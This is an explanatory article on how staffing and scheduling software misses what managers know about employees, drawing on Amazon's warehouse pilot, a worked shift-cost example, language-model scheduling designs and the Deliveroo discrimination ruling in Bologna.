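# Limits of automated staffing and workload recommendations that lack a manager's knowledge of employees

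## Staffing software and the supervisor's knowledge

Warehouses, shops and hospitals use staffing software to recommend who works which shift, how much work each person gets and where people should move during the day. The software uses records such as demand forecasts, hours worked, attendance and output. A supervisor sees many of the same records and also talks to the people on the shift. An employee may tell the supervisor about a death in the family, or the supervisor may notice that a normally quick worker has been slow for a week, and this information may never be entered into the software. The supervisor's decision about a person can therefore differ from the software's recommendation on the same day, even if the software makes no calculation errors and the supervisor has only average judgment.

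A *staffing recommendation* is the software's proposal about who works, when, where or how much. An *override* is a manager's decision to change or reject it. *Outside information* is any fact relevant to the decision that is not among the software's inputs, like the death in the family. Staffing recommendations are part of *algorithmic management*, which *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) defines as the use of software to fully or partly automate tasks that human managers traditionally carried out. The software need not include artificial intelligence. A fixed rule that gives the next order to the next free worker also counts.

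### Amazon's pilot

In June 2026 Business Insider reported, based on internal planning documents, that Amazon was testing software that recommends where warehouse managers should move staff. The tool, Full Facility Load Balancing, forecasts package volumes, recalculates how many people each role needs and proposes moves between roles, according to AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026). It repeats this about every three minutes.

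The pilot targets Container Build, where workers load packages into outbound carts. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) reports that Amazon aims to extend the software to all its robotics-equipped fulfilment centres in North America within the year. The planning documents put the potential saving at nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the projected gain seems to be almost entirely paid time. Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

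A second Business Insider report, in July, drew on internal Slack messages as well as planning documents. Some managers were ignoring the recommendations, asking engineers to turn the automation off or finding other ways round it. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, sets out their reasons. Managers said the software overreacted to short dips in package volume, recommended staff cuts that made no sense on the floor, and took people away from urgent work. Other complaints were that managers could not reassign idle workers and that workers could not take new tasks while different systems synchronised. One manager blamed the automated moves for packages that kept circling the building instead of going through on the first pass.

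Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) reproduces a message in which another manager asked whether the software understood that Henry, who is six foot three and weighs 250 pounds, is "way better at chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67, under five feet tall and under 100 pounds.

Only some of these complaints involve knowledge that a manager has and the company could not easily get. Systems that fail to synchronise are an engineering fault. Overreaction to a dip in volume may be a tuning problem, and Amazon has had it before. In the spring of 2019 the company told managers at BFI4, one of its flagship warehouses, to rely on AutoFlow, an earlier program that refreshed its recommendations every 15 minutes. At first AutoFlow responded to modest shifts in demand by sending workers to new stations and then ordering them back a couple of hours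 later, according to BloombergQuint's *Inside Amazon's Flagship Fulfillment Center Where Machines Run the Show*. Shobe, who then ran the warehouse's shipping department, recalled that "my team would operate better than the software" in the early days. Shobe may well have been right, but AutoFlow got better over time, and Amazon was right to expect that it would. Improvements to the software will probably resolve some of the 2026 complaints too.

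The case of Henry and Henrietta is different, though perhaps not quite in the way the manager intended. A company can record how well each person does each task, and that record would be better evidence than height and age, which are only proxies for ability at the task. If the software treated the two workers as interchangeable, it missed something real. But the manager cites their size and age as evidence and does not mention how either had performed, while a supervisor who had watched both at work would know much more.

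Managers also have their own interests. Some wanted to keep more people in their areas to protect their output, and BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* presents that worry as a main reason for the resistance. Amazon acknowledged in internal documents that some sites were overstaffed. An override can therefore reflect information the software lacks or a preference for spare staff, and a log does not show which.

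### From advice to enforcement

An *advisory* system lets the manager decline a recommendation, while an *enforced* system limits or blocks departures from it. Amazon's planners took the managers' resistance as a reason to move from advice to enforcement. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," they wrote in a planning document that Shopifreaks quotes. In another document, which IT之家 translates, they argued that good recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would undercut even the best model unless the system constrained them. Their roadmap included limits on how far a manager could depart from the software's numbers. Their measures of success for 2026 included a fall in manual interventions, which doesn't distinguish sound overrides from foolish ones.

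The planners also argued that without enforcement, Amazon could not really tell how accurate the algorithm was. This argument has some merit. Suppose the software recommends moving four people from packing to loading and the manager moves nobody. Packing goes fine, but nobody finds out whether four more people would have cleared the backlog in loading. Comparing the shifts on which managers complied with the shifts on which they refused does not help much, since they presumably refused when something about the shift looked odd to them.

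Still, the argument supports less than the planners wanted. Anyone can check a forecast without the manager's cooperation. If the software predicts an hour-long lull and volume recovers after ten minutes, the package counts show the error whatever the manager did about staffing. Amazon could test the effect of the staffing moves without a permanent rule by requiring compliance on a random selection of shifts, except in emergencies, and comparing the results with those from the other shifts.

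There is a more awkward problem. Enforcement tests the software only against outcomes that the company records. If a recommendation sends an unwell employee to the hardest station and the packages leave on time, the test comes out clean. (Whether managers' overrides improve results even on the recorded measures is an empirical question with its own literature.)

Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the July report was wrong. Its spokesperson said that the company was testing the technology at a small number of US sites, and that the software gave managers better information but left the final staffing decisions to them. The spokesperson also said that some of the material came from an early planning document, that the Slack channel had only a few managers and existed to collect constructive criticism during the pilot, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.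 Amazon describes its other tools similarly. Greenawalt (2025), in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*, presents Eluna as an AI system that helps warehouse operators make better-informed decisions.

Amazon has a fair point about the size of the sample. A feedback channel for a pilot will fill up with reports of faults, and the accounts of the July report do not include the number of recommendations that managers accepted without comment. Amazon's reply is weaker on who makes the final decision. Its statement and its documents do not contradict each other, because managers can have the final say during the pilot and lose it later under the plan.

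Amazon has already tested enforcement. Soon after the first test, one manager asked for it to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later, and a product manager agreed within minutes to suspend it. Elsewhere in the company, automated labour planning is well past the pilot stage. *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics*, a page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, credits an Amazon engineer with a platform that powers labour planning across more than 100 North American sort centres and is moving the organisation towards "hands-off-the-wheel" planning. Planning labour in advance differs from moving people every few minutes, but both are moving towards greater automation.

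Amazon says it has kept a safeguard usually called a *human in the loop*, which means that a person can examine and change a decision before it takes effect. A manager needs both powers, and a company can grant them on paper but withhold them in practice. At BFI4 in 2019, managers could override AutoFlow if they saw something go wrong, but they were mostly under orders to "sit on their hands", in BloombergQuint's phrase. Shobe said the early message was to let the train hit the wall and learn from it. Although the system was designed to be advisory, the way it was used made it close to enforced. On a three-minute cycle, even a manager with full permission to change a recommendation may have no time to examine it before the next one arrives.

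### Why mental health is harder

The Amazon dispute is about operational context and physical ability. None of the reported complaints concerns an employee's mental health, so the case is not evidence on that subject. Mental health is a harder instance of the same problem. Anyone on the floor can see how tall Henry is, and his height will be the same next month, but depression is private and changes over time. An employer may have no business recording it at all, and a note made in March may be wrong by May. Employees often do not disclose it, so the supervisor may lack this information, as the software does.

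In a hypothetical case, a warehouse employee with five years of good attendance lost her father two weeks ago. She is barely sleeping, and she has told only her shift lead, in confidence. The software has a record of a reliable worker with no restrictions, so it recommends her for the busiest station on the night shift. The recommendation is sensible given that record. More computing power or a better model would not help, because the data does not include her father's death or her lack of sleep.

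The shift lead would choose somebody else. An advisory system allows this, although having to give written reasons would make it hard for the lead to keep what the employee said private. Under an enforced system with no exceptions, the employee goes to the busy station. If the employee had told nobody, the lead might well have approved the recommendation too, because a human reviewer can add outside information only if they have it.

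Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, makes a broader version of this complaint. Mentoring, informal leadership and creative work are hard to measure, so algorithmic evaluations leave them out. Konjen argues that even where data exist, algorithms often lack the sensitivity to context needed to interpret them. The paper is conceptual and reports no new data, so it states the concern rather than proving it. The claim about interpretation may become outdated as models improve, but the claim about unmeasured work does not depend on model quality. Konjen suggests that large language models could now bring peer feedback and team climate into such decisions, which would give the software some of the information it lacks. Using information shared in confidence, such as a bereavement, would still require permission, however good the model.

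### How common the software is

Algorithmic management is common, though Amazon is an unusually automated employer. The best evidence on employers comes from a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Milanez and colleagues published in February 2025. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD. Use was already widespread in most of the six countries. New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work*, a secondary account, gives the OECD's figures as 90% of US companies and 79% of companies in the four European countries surveyed.

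Those percentages are for algorithmic management as a whole, and they set a ceiling on the share of firms that use staffing recommendations. A follow-up report from the OECD lists the fifteen uses that the survey covered:

| Type of tool | Uses |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Allocating work schedules; allocating work activities; assigning clients to workers; giving task instructions |
| Monitoring | Completion of work; working time; speed; content or tone of conversations, calls and emails; location; fatigue or alertness; health and safety |
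| Evaluation | Setting targets; rewarding good performance; sanctioning poor performance; keeping a performance leaderboard |

Only the first two uses plainly produce staffing recommendations in the sense used here. A firm that only tracks working time still counts as a user of algorithmic management. The mix of tools also varies between countries, and evaluation tools are very common only in the United States, according to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces*. The list includes fatigue and alertness among the things that software can already monitor. Employers can therefore supply some of the information their software lacks by collecting more data, with some loss of privacy for the people they monitor.

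A newer survey, AIM-WORK, covers the subject from the workers' side. It ran in 2024 and 2025 and is representative of the working-age population in all 27 European Union member states. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, the report on its results, states that over 90% of EU workers use digital devices. Most employers could therefore collect much of the data that algorithmic management needs, a record of who did what and when, although using a device does not mean that a worker is managed by software.

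The managers in the OECD survey mostly liked the tools and thought that algorithmic management often improved the quality of their decisions and their own job satisfaction. The survey did not test the decisions themselves. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* also reports the managers' concerns that accountability was unclear, that the tools' logic was hard to follow, and that the tools did not adequately protect workers' health. Health is harder to protect when the logic is hard to follow, because a manager who cannot tell why the software proposed a move cannot tell whether it already allowed for a worker's condition or whether the proposal needs correcting.

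## How a staffing recommendation is computed and what it leaves out

Staffing software usually forecasts demand, converts the forecast into hours of labour, assigns people to those hours, and revises the assignments during the day. Information that the manager has and the software lacks can matter at any of these steps, but it matters most when the software assigns a named person to a particular shift.

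### Forecasting demand and converting it to hours

The forecast is about customers or parcels, not employees. Workday's *Concept: Labor Demand Forecasting*, part of the administrator guide to its personnel software, describes a machine-learning engine that predicts sales, foot traffic and transaction volume from past figures. Users can scale the forecast up or down for a season or special event, then press a button to turn it into staffing plans.

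The simplest calculation divides the expected work by a standard rate. If a shop expects 600 transactions on Saturday and a cashier handles 30 an hour, the shop needs 20 cashier-hours. An employee of the British retailer Schuh told the technology site Motherboard that the retailer's software calculated hours from the number of pairs of shoes sold, so staff lost time from their shifts when fewer customers came in.

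A standard rate, such as thirty transactions an hour, is an average, so an hour from a cashier who has barely slept for a week counts the same as an hour from anyone else. A supervisor who knows how tired the cashier is might accept the forecast and still want an extra person on the tills.

Managers can lack information at this stage too. Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* describes an experiment in which Lambert, Henly, Jarpe and Schoeny randomly assigned some stores in a women's clothing chain to post four weeks of schedules at the start of each month. Employees in those stores found their schedules no more predictable than employees in the other stores did, partly because managers kept changing the posted schedules. Headquarters often told managers late about a sale, a shipment or the payroll budget. In a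 separate study at Gap, a manager with four days' notice of a visit from corporate leadership had to add 100 to 150 hours. In these cases headquarters had the missing information, and managers could not have learned it by knowing their staff well.

### Assigning people to shifts

Once the software has the required hours, it has to decide who works them. A basic version of the problem looks like this:

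$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_{i}\sum_{s}\sum_{t} c_{i,s,t}\,x_{i,s,t}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i} x_{i,s,t}=r_{s,t},\qquad \sum_{s} x_{i,s,t}\le 1,\qquad x_{i,s,t}\le a_{i,s,t},\qquad x_{i,s,t}\in\{0,1\}$$

Here *i* stands for an employee, *s* for a type of shift (day, evening or night) and *t* for a date. The software chooses only *x*, which is 1 if the employee works that shift on that date and 0 otherwise. The cost of the assignment, *c*, can include wages, an overtime premium and any penalty the company attaches to an unwelcome shift. The forecast gives *r*, the number of people the shift needs. Availability, *a*, is 1 if the employee can work the shift and 0 if not.

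The top line is the *objective*, the quantity the software minimises, which here is total cost. The second line holds the *constraints*, the rules every schedule must satisfy. Every shift gets exactly the number of people it needs, nobody works more than one shift a day, and nobody works a shift when they are unavailable.

Jha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced, Data-Driven Personalized and Equitable Clinician Scheduling*, built a scheduler for an outpatient pain clinic with the same 0-or-1 variable and much the same constraints, plus a minimum and maximum number of shifts for each clinician and a limit on weekend work. Its four goals are non-financial. In order of priority, they are to match each clinician's contracted share of clinical time, spread the types of shift evenly, favour days when the clinician is likely to be available, and keep close to the previous month's schedule.

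In the basic formula, a fact about a particular employee can affect the recommendation only if it changes *c* or *a*. The formula therefore treats two employees with identical numbers as interchangeable, which was the Amazon manager's complaint about Henry and Henrietta.

Comparing more schedules does not solve this problem. Harri, a vendor, advertises a scheduler that evaluates 57 million permutations in under 30 seconds and delivers a finished schedule with "no tweaking, no second-guessing". That is fewer than the 479 million ways to assign twelve people to twelve different shifts, though a good solver can rule out most combinations without examining them. More fundamentally, the software scores every schedule using the same costs and availability.

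### An example with three employees

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cai must cover tomorrow's day, evening and night shifts, one each. The records show all three as available for everything. Their costs are as follows:

| Employee | Day | Evening | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 105 | 110 |
| Ben | 90 | 110 | 140 |
| Cai | 95 | 100 | 135 |

There are only six possible plans:

| Day | Evening | Night | Total cost |
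|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Cai | Ana | 300 |
| Cai | Ben | Ana | 315 |
| Ben | Ana | Cai | 330 |
| Cai | Ana | Ben | 340 |
| Ana | Cai | Ben | 340 |
| Ana | Ben | Cai | 345 |

The software recommends the plan that costs 300, with Ana on nights. Ana's manager knows that she is recovering from depression and that night work disrupts her sleep. If the manager sets her availability for nights to 0, the software rules out the top two plans, and the best remaining one costs 330. That plan moves Ana to the evening and Cai to the night.

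The next plan depends on how the manager expresses the objection. If the manager only rejects the first plan and asks for the next cheapest, the software returns the one that costs 315, which still has Ana on nights. The rejection rules out one plan but doesn't specify which part of it was wrong.

The manager could instead add a penalty *p* to Ana's night cost. The originally cheapest plan would then cost 300 + *p*, so any penalty above 30 would move her off nights. At exactly 30, the two plans would tie.

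A penalty is weaker than a ban because the amount needed to keep Ana off nights depends on everyone else's costs. If Cai's night cost rose to 160 next Tuesday, the best plan without Ana on nights would cost 340, and a penalty of 35 would keep her off nights tomorrow but not on Tuesday. A ban would hold on both days, but if Ben and Cai were also unavailable for nights, no schedule would satisfy the rules and somebody would have to relax one. A ban seems the better choice for a health problem, while a penalty suits a mild preference.

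The figure of 30 is the employer's extra cost for one day, which the software can calculate without any information about Ana's health. It does not measure the harm to her. To use it, the manager only has to judge whether keeping her off nights is worth at least 30, without putting a price on her depression. The change also puts Cai on nights, and the manager may know nothing about how well Cai sleeps.

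Ana might try to solve the problem by stating a preference. Workday's *Workforce Scheduling Management Software* advertises matching workers' preferences with business demand. Beisen, a Chinese personnel software company, launched a scheduler in August 2026 that lets employees submit preferred shift times and lengths in advance. According to 中华网's *北森Mavens AI排班专家上线，推动企业劳动力管理走向精益化* (2026), the software combines these preferences with demand forecasts, limits on hours and night work, and a table of employees' skills. But the formula may receive Ana's preference for evenings without the reason for it, in which case the software would give her recovery the same weight as a colleague's wish to be home for a football match. If the company sets the penalty for ignoring a preference at 10, the plan with Ana on nights totals 310, and the software still chooses it.

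### Revising the plan during the day

In September 2026 the Japanese company Crossbit updated its automated roster software to handle absences in the middle of the month. The software starts from the published roster and proposes changes that limit the disruption, and the user can compare them on screen, according to クラウド Watch's *クロスビット、AIシフト自動作成「らくしふオートメーション」に月中の欠勤対応機能を追加* (2026). This leaves far more room for human judgement than Amazon's three-minute cycle.

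Coordinators who change an optimised schedule by hand in real time may not realise how the changes affect the rest of it, as *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) points out. In the example above, a manager who swaps Ana with Ben instead of Cai gets the same protection, but from a plan that comes to 340 rather than 330. A tool built for the paper displays the consequences of a change, and employees of a company called Terranova produced better modified schedules, and produced them faster, with it than without it. So a manager with good outside information can still benefit from software when using that information to change a schedule.

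Recalculation can also undo a manager's correction. If the manager moves Ana off the night shift by hand but leaves her night availability at 1, the next run may well propose that shift for her again.

### Five ways to lose a relevant fact

The formula did not include the fact about Ana's sleep. Facts like this are left out for five main reasons: nobody recorded them, they are kept in a separate health or personnel file, they are represented only by a proxy, they are recorded but not included in the objective or constraints, or the record is out of date.

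In Ana's case nobody recorded the fact. She told her manager in conversation, and the manager typed nothing. Employers could catch some facts of this kind with a form or a notes field, but only if people use it, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may choose not to leave notes. Other unrecorded facts never take the form of a statement at all. A shift lead may notice that a normally talkative colleague has stopped joining the others at lunch, and would probably feel foolish entering that in a scheduling system. (Whether sensors can detect such changes is a separate question.)

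A fact may also sit in a file that the scheduler cannot read. If an occupational health adviser recommends in writing that Ana avoid nights, and the personnel department stores the letter in her confidential file, the scheduler may still assign her nights even though the company has an accurate record of the advice. Ordinary leave can be missed in the same way. MangoApps, which sells scheduling software, describes an employee whose manager approved time off by email but whose leave never reached the posted schedule. It calls such a schedule "technically optimal and operationally wrong". Skedulo, another vendor, reports that many organisations track leave and preferences in spreadsheets outside the scheduling platform, and that the reasoning behind years of decisions is often lost when the person who maintains the spreadsheet leaves. Both companies sell a remedy, so they have a reason to stress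 the problem, but their accounts are plausible.

Employers have good reason to keep health files separate, unlike stray spreadsheets. But the scheduler only needs a 0 for Ana's availability on nights, which the personnel department can send without sharing the letter or the diagnosis.

Proxies are harder to deal with, because the software has a number that is easily mistaken for the fact it stands in for. A warehouse worker interviewed for *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) said the tracking system had logged her working time as a break. When managers asked why she had been on break for an hour, she told them she hadn't been, and they believed her because they knew her. She considered herself lucky to have a decent relationship with them, which suggests that a new or unpopular worker with the same false record might have fared worse. Another worker objected that applying the same metrics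 to every task ignores how much harder some tasks are.

Schedulers can use such numbers to assign shifts. Legion, a vendor, advertises using behavioural data and productivity scores to schedule top performers at peak times. If Ana slowed down while she was ill, a productivity score would show the drop but not its cause. The software might then give her quieter shifts, which could help her recover or leave her with fewer hours than she needs, and the score would not show which.

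Availability can itself be a proxy. Jha and colleagues trained their prediction model on schedules, labelling clinicians available on days they were scheduled to work and unavailable on other working days, apart from corrections drawn from notes. This rule counts a clinician as unavailable on a Tuesday when they were willing to work but were not on the roster, and as available on a day when they came in exhausted.

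In other cases the employer has the fact on record, but the formula doesn't use it. Kyle, a former Target employee, complained to Motherboard that scheduling software doesn't account for the other 51 weeks of the year, in which a worker may not have seen their family. Software may have no record of family visits, but an employer's attendance data would normally show who worked the last three holidays. A company could set the formula to penalize assigning those workers a fourth, or forbid it. If it does neither, the data has no effect. Paychex says scheduling tools "enforce only the rules they are configured with".

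People on opposite sides of the industry agree about who is responsible for this. Motherboard quotes an executive at Kronos, a large vendor of scheduling software, as saying of the company's algorithm, "It does whatever you want it to do." Carlos Aramayo, the president of a hospitality workers' union local, told the US Senate that taxing working conditions were "management decisions" and not inevitable results of the software, according to Moneywise. Although the executive was defending the product and Aramayo was criticising employers, both are right that somebody chooses the objective. This gap is also the easiest of the five to close because the data already exists.

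Finally, a record can go out of date before the software uses it. *Optimization Helps Scheduling Nursing Staff at the Long-Term Care Homes* (2021) describes a pilot in Toronto in which some nurses handed in their availability forms late, so nurse managers had to use their historical availability, without any ranking of shifts. Managers also had to change finished schedules by hand when leave requests came in late. MangoApps warns that if data sits in a separate system that synchronises only overnight, the software may assign a forklift driver whose certification lapsed on Tuesday.

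Health information can go out of date whether an employee's health improves or worsens. Ana may relapse after her manager lifts the ban on night shifts. She may also recover by the summer and want the night premium back, while a rule from March still keeps her on evenings. A ban with a review date would handle her recovery better than a permanent ban.

### Inaccurate inputs

Some inputs are wrong from the start, and employees can have reasons to misreport them. In the Toronto pilot, nurses ranked most shifts as "most preferred". The paper suggests they may have feared getting fewer shifts if they gave low rankings. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (2020) raises the possibility that employees might instead understate their availability, claiming to be free only at peak hours to get the most desirable shifts. It adds that availability entered by someone else may also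 be inaccurate. Ana could easily mark herself available for nights because she needs the money, and the software would then have a clear, recent but misleading statement from her.

*The impact of input inaccuracy on leveraging AI tools*, a 2025 working paper by Kwon, Moreno and Raman, takes its evidence from algorithmic labour scheduling. *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules* cites it among related research on retail staffing. *AI Powered Analytics*, a summary of scheduling research by the vendor Indeavor, cites a Harvard Business write-up of a study of 99 million shifts, in which managers overrode the AI-generated schedule for 84% of shifts. Indeavor does not name the study, which may or may not be Kwon, Moreno and Raman's.

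Indeavor, which sells software for managing the inputs, treats the 84% as a sign that they were bad. That is one plausible explanation, but, as at Amazon, a count of overrides does not show why managers made them or how large the changes were. Moving a start time by 15 minutes and replacing the employee could both count as overrides.

Wrong inputs and missing inputs need different fixes. A manager who finds a mistake in Ana's availability can correct one field, which fixes the next schedule and every later one. But the manager can't record that Ana "can work, but not at night" if the software has no field for it. For example, the scheduler that Jha and colleagues built records availability by whole days, and they list partial availability as future work.

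### What language models change

Language models can extract facts written in ordinary sentences. This is useful because conventional scheduling software needs numbers and categories, and much of what employees tell their employers arrives as messages. Jha and colleagues describe clinics where staff enter preferences in a scheduling platform and schedulers review them by hand, apply them inconsistently or ignore them.

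Their remedy uses FLAN-T5, a small language model from Google that runs on the clinic's own hardware. A statistical model first estimates the probability that a clinician is available on a given day, say 92%. The language model then reads any note for that day. If the note mentions an interview, a holiday or an illness, the probability drops to zero. Otherwise it stays at 92%. The system logs each decision and the text behind it so that a person can check the decision later.

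The method classes notes such as "overtime" and "stayed late" as signs that the clinician was available, so they don't change the estimate. A supervisor who saw "stayed late" for the third time in a week might well read it as a warning. The method loses this information because it has only two labels. A current language model could flag the pattern if somebody designed the system to look for it, and the paper proposes looking for subtler signals than a yes or no.

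The results give little evidence of how well the approach would work on real messages, because the researchers used synthetic schedules and had a separate language model write notes for 10% of the assigned shifts. Over six months the optimiser filled every required shift, while the comparison schedules filled between 68% and 100% of procedure shifts, depending on the month. But full coverage was one of the constraints, so any schedule that satisfied them would have scored 100%. The evaluation also omits fatigue and well-being. The researchers plan to measure these in later work, as well as benchmark the note-reading and test what happens when clinicians leave fewer notes.

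Other researchers give language models a larger part in the assignment. *MAPLE* (2026) tests a language-model planner on a one-week roster for 38 nurses, with day, evening and night shifts. The planner must cover every shift and give each nurse at most one shift a day. It should then share the work fairly and meet preferences where it can. The planner receives changes as sentences, such as a nurse's wish to have the second day off if possible, or a temporary rule against extra evening shifts for nurses who have already worked a night.

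*MAPLE* instructs the planner to treat the supplied tables as the source of truth. This is sensible in a test because researchers can check the answers, but it excludes any fact that nobody has put into a table or a request. A later update can replace the table of preferences, and a nurse's earlier request is then lost unless the new table includes it.

A more cautious design keeps the language model away from the final calculation. *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (2025) uses a language model to write the objective and constraints of an optimisation problem, which a conventional solver can then solve. *Engineering an Agentic Scheduler* (Sze and Zhang, Microsoft's developer blog, November 2026) describes a system in which a language model reasons about where to place sessions while the scheduling process stays deterministic and inspectable.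 Its opening example is a sports team's training programme, but the same division of labour would suit staffing. A manager can check whether "no nights for Ana" is among the constraints much more easily than whether a language model gave it enough weight.

Commercial products are moving towards wider access to written information. Glean's *How to implement AI tools for effective shift scheduling* argues that connecting a company's information matters more than using a sophisticated model, because scheduling depends on information spread across personnel, operations and communication tools. Glean recommends systems that respect existing permissions. Such an assistant could find leave that a manager approved by email, but it should not open Ana's health file for a user who isn't allowed to read it.

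Language models can also replace the person who would have heard what the system doesn't record. Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford, reports that AI chatbots stand in for most forms of human management in ride-hailing and delivery work. Workers use them to cancel shifts, dispute pay and ask for help in emergencies. When a driver cancels a shift, a chatbot records the cancellation, but a dispatcher on the phone might also have noticed that the driver sounded unwell and asked about it.

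Some information is never written down, so even a better model could not use it. Ana spoke to her manager and left no written message. A colleague may have noticed that she looked worn out but not mentioned it to anyone. Another employee in her position may have told no one at work. Employers could record and transcribe more conversations, but people who know they are being recorded may well say less.

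When the manager does know, a language model can make that knowledge easier to use. The manager could type "keep Ana off nights until the end of March", and the model could turn this into a constraint with an expiry date. The schedule would then reflect her condition, and only Ana and her manager would need to know the reason.

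## How acting on incomplete data harms workers

Incomplete data harms an employee only if an assignment or penalty was bad for that person and knowing the missing fact would have prevented it. For example, if Ana was the only person available for the night shift and her manager would have sent her even knowing the missing fact, the gap in the data made no difference. Surveys of tens of thousands of workers provide evidence about the first condition, but evidence about the second comes mostly from one court case, press reports about one company and a few individual disputes.

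### Four routes to harm

Acting on incomplete data harms workers most directly by giving them more work than they can currently handle. Occupational health researchers often explain stress as the result of job demands that exceed the resources a worker has to meet them, such as control over the pace or help from colleagues. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026) applies that model to management by software. Grief reduces a worker's capacity to meet demands, but software that plans from a standard rate keeps assigning her the same amount of work. She may keep up for a while by skipping breaks, so her output would look normal until she could no longer cope.

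In an extreme case, Amazon emailed Alberto Castillo, a worker at its Staten Island warehouse, in September 2020 to say that it expected him back on the night shift on 1 October. Castillo had suffered extensive brain damage after catching the coronavirus, and doctors had told his wife that he would never work again, according to The New York Times' *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (2021). She had been telling Amazon about his condition for months. The message distressed his family, and although Castillo could not go in, a worker with a less obvious illness might have tried.

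Shift times can do harm even when the workload is light. A night shift may end an hour before a therapy appointment, or changing start times may disrupt the sleep of someone recovering from depression. *Shift Work and Psychological Distress Among Healthcare Workers* found more distress and poorer sleep among shift workers than among regular day workers. After the researchers accounted for sleep quality, the direct link between shift work and distress was no longer statistically significant, which is consistent with shift work causing distress by disrupting sleep. But distress also keeps people awake, so it could be causing the poor sleep instead. Many of the shift workers in the study also worked 24-hour duties, which are much harsher than an ordinary night shift.

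An employer can also count absences without asking about the reasons. Two shifts missed for hospital tests then look the same as two shifts missed through oversleeping, and the worker who had the tests can later be given a warning, offered a worse choice of shifts or dismissed.

Finally, where better assignments go to faster workers, an illness that lowers an employee's recorded performance can lead to worse assignments, which lower it further. Suppose a warehouse uses software that gives day shifts to whoever packs fastest. Ana normally packs 100 items an hour and her nearest rival packs 95. Depression slows Ana to 90, so the software moves her to nights. She sleeps badly on that schedule and slows to 85. To get her day shifts back, she now has to pack more than 95 items an hour while working nights.

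A supervisor with a paper attendance sheet can punish a sick employee just as unfairly, but software makes it easier to apply one rule to thousands of people without anyone hearing their explanations. This is roughly what happened at Deliveroo.

### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

Until November 2020, Deliveroo's food couriers in Italy could book work sessions for the following week through a calendar that opened on Mondays. The calendar did not open to everyone at once. Deliveroo let riders in at three different times according to a score, and each group could book only what earlier groups had left. The Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021), the labour court's order in the case, sets out the system and includes the testimony of a rider, Antonio Prisco, who had been in all three groups:

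| Calendar opened | Riders admitted | Weekly hours Prisco said he could book |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The 15% with the best scores | As many as 40 |
| 15:00 | The next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | Everyone else | One or two, sometimes none |

The score had two components. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session but did not log in within 15 minutes of its start. Participation measured how often the rider was available at the busiest times, from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. Riders had to be inside the delivery zone to log in, because the app checked their location.

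The two sides disagreed about whether late cancellations lowered a rider's score. Deliveroo told the court that a rider could cancel up to the start of a session without any effect. But it warned riders on its website that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice could lower their statistics, and the judge found that it could, at least through participation. Prisco testified that late cancellations one July had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the middle group to the last. He estimated that he lost between 11 and 16 hours of work a week because of the drop. The order does not record why he cancelled.

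Three unions sued Deliveroo in December 2019. Their main complaint was that riders who joined a strike lost points for missing their sessions, but they also raised illness, disability and childcare. On 31 December 2020 the judge, Chiara Zompì, ruled that the booking system was indirectly discriminatory, meaning that an apparently neutral rule put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The central finding concerned strikers, but Zompì added that the same reasoning applied to riders who were ill, because Deliveroo, as it had expressly acknowledged, did not know and did not want to know why a rider had missed a session. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo’s algorithm*, notes that commentators welcomed the ruling as the first of its kind in Europe.

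Deliveroo argued that its riders were self-employed, that booking was optional and that riders could also log in without a reservation. Prisco said he had never managed to log in that way because he had never found a free slot. The company also argued that a sick rider could protect their score by logging in and then delivering nothing. Zompì answered that the rider would first have to travel to the delivery zone, which someone at home ill or with a sick child normally cannot do. Deliveroo never explained to the court exactly how it calculated the scores, and the judge held that it should have.

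Deliveroo's own witness said that the company considered the reason for a missed session in two cases, when an accident stopped the rider from working consecutive shifts and when the site crashed. Staff then ran a program that simulated attendance, so the rider kept the old score. Deliveroo therefore had a way to correct scores, but its procedures excluded illness, and a rider with a doctor's note had nowhere to send it. The problem was more that Deliveroo chose not to use this information than that it failed to obtain it.

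The scoring rule could also produce a loop in which the riders with the least work waited longest for their scores to recover. Deliveroo calculated the statistics over the last 14 days worked, not the last 14 calendar days. A rider who worked five days a week would clear a bad day from the record in just under three weeks. A rider who had fallen into the last group, and could get only one session a week, would need about fourteen weeks.

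The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 plus legal costs and to publish the decision on its website. It did not order the company to modify the algorithm, because Deliveroo had dropped the ranking on 2 November, before the ruling. IOE's *Bologna Labour Court held a previously used algorithm of a platform company*, a summary from an employers' organisation, wrongly reports that the court ordered a modification.

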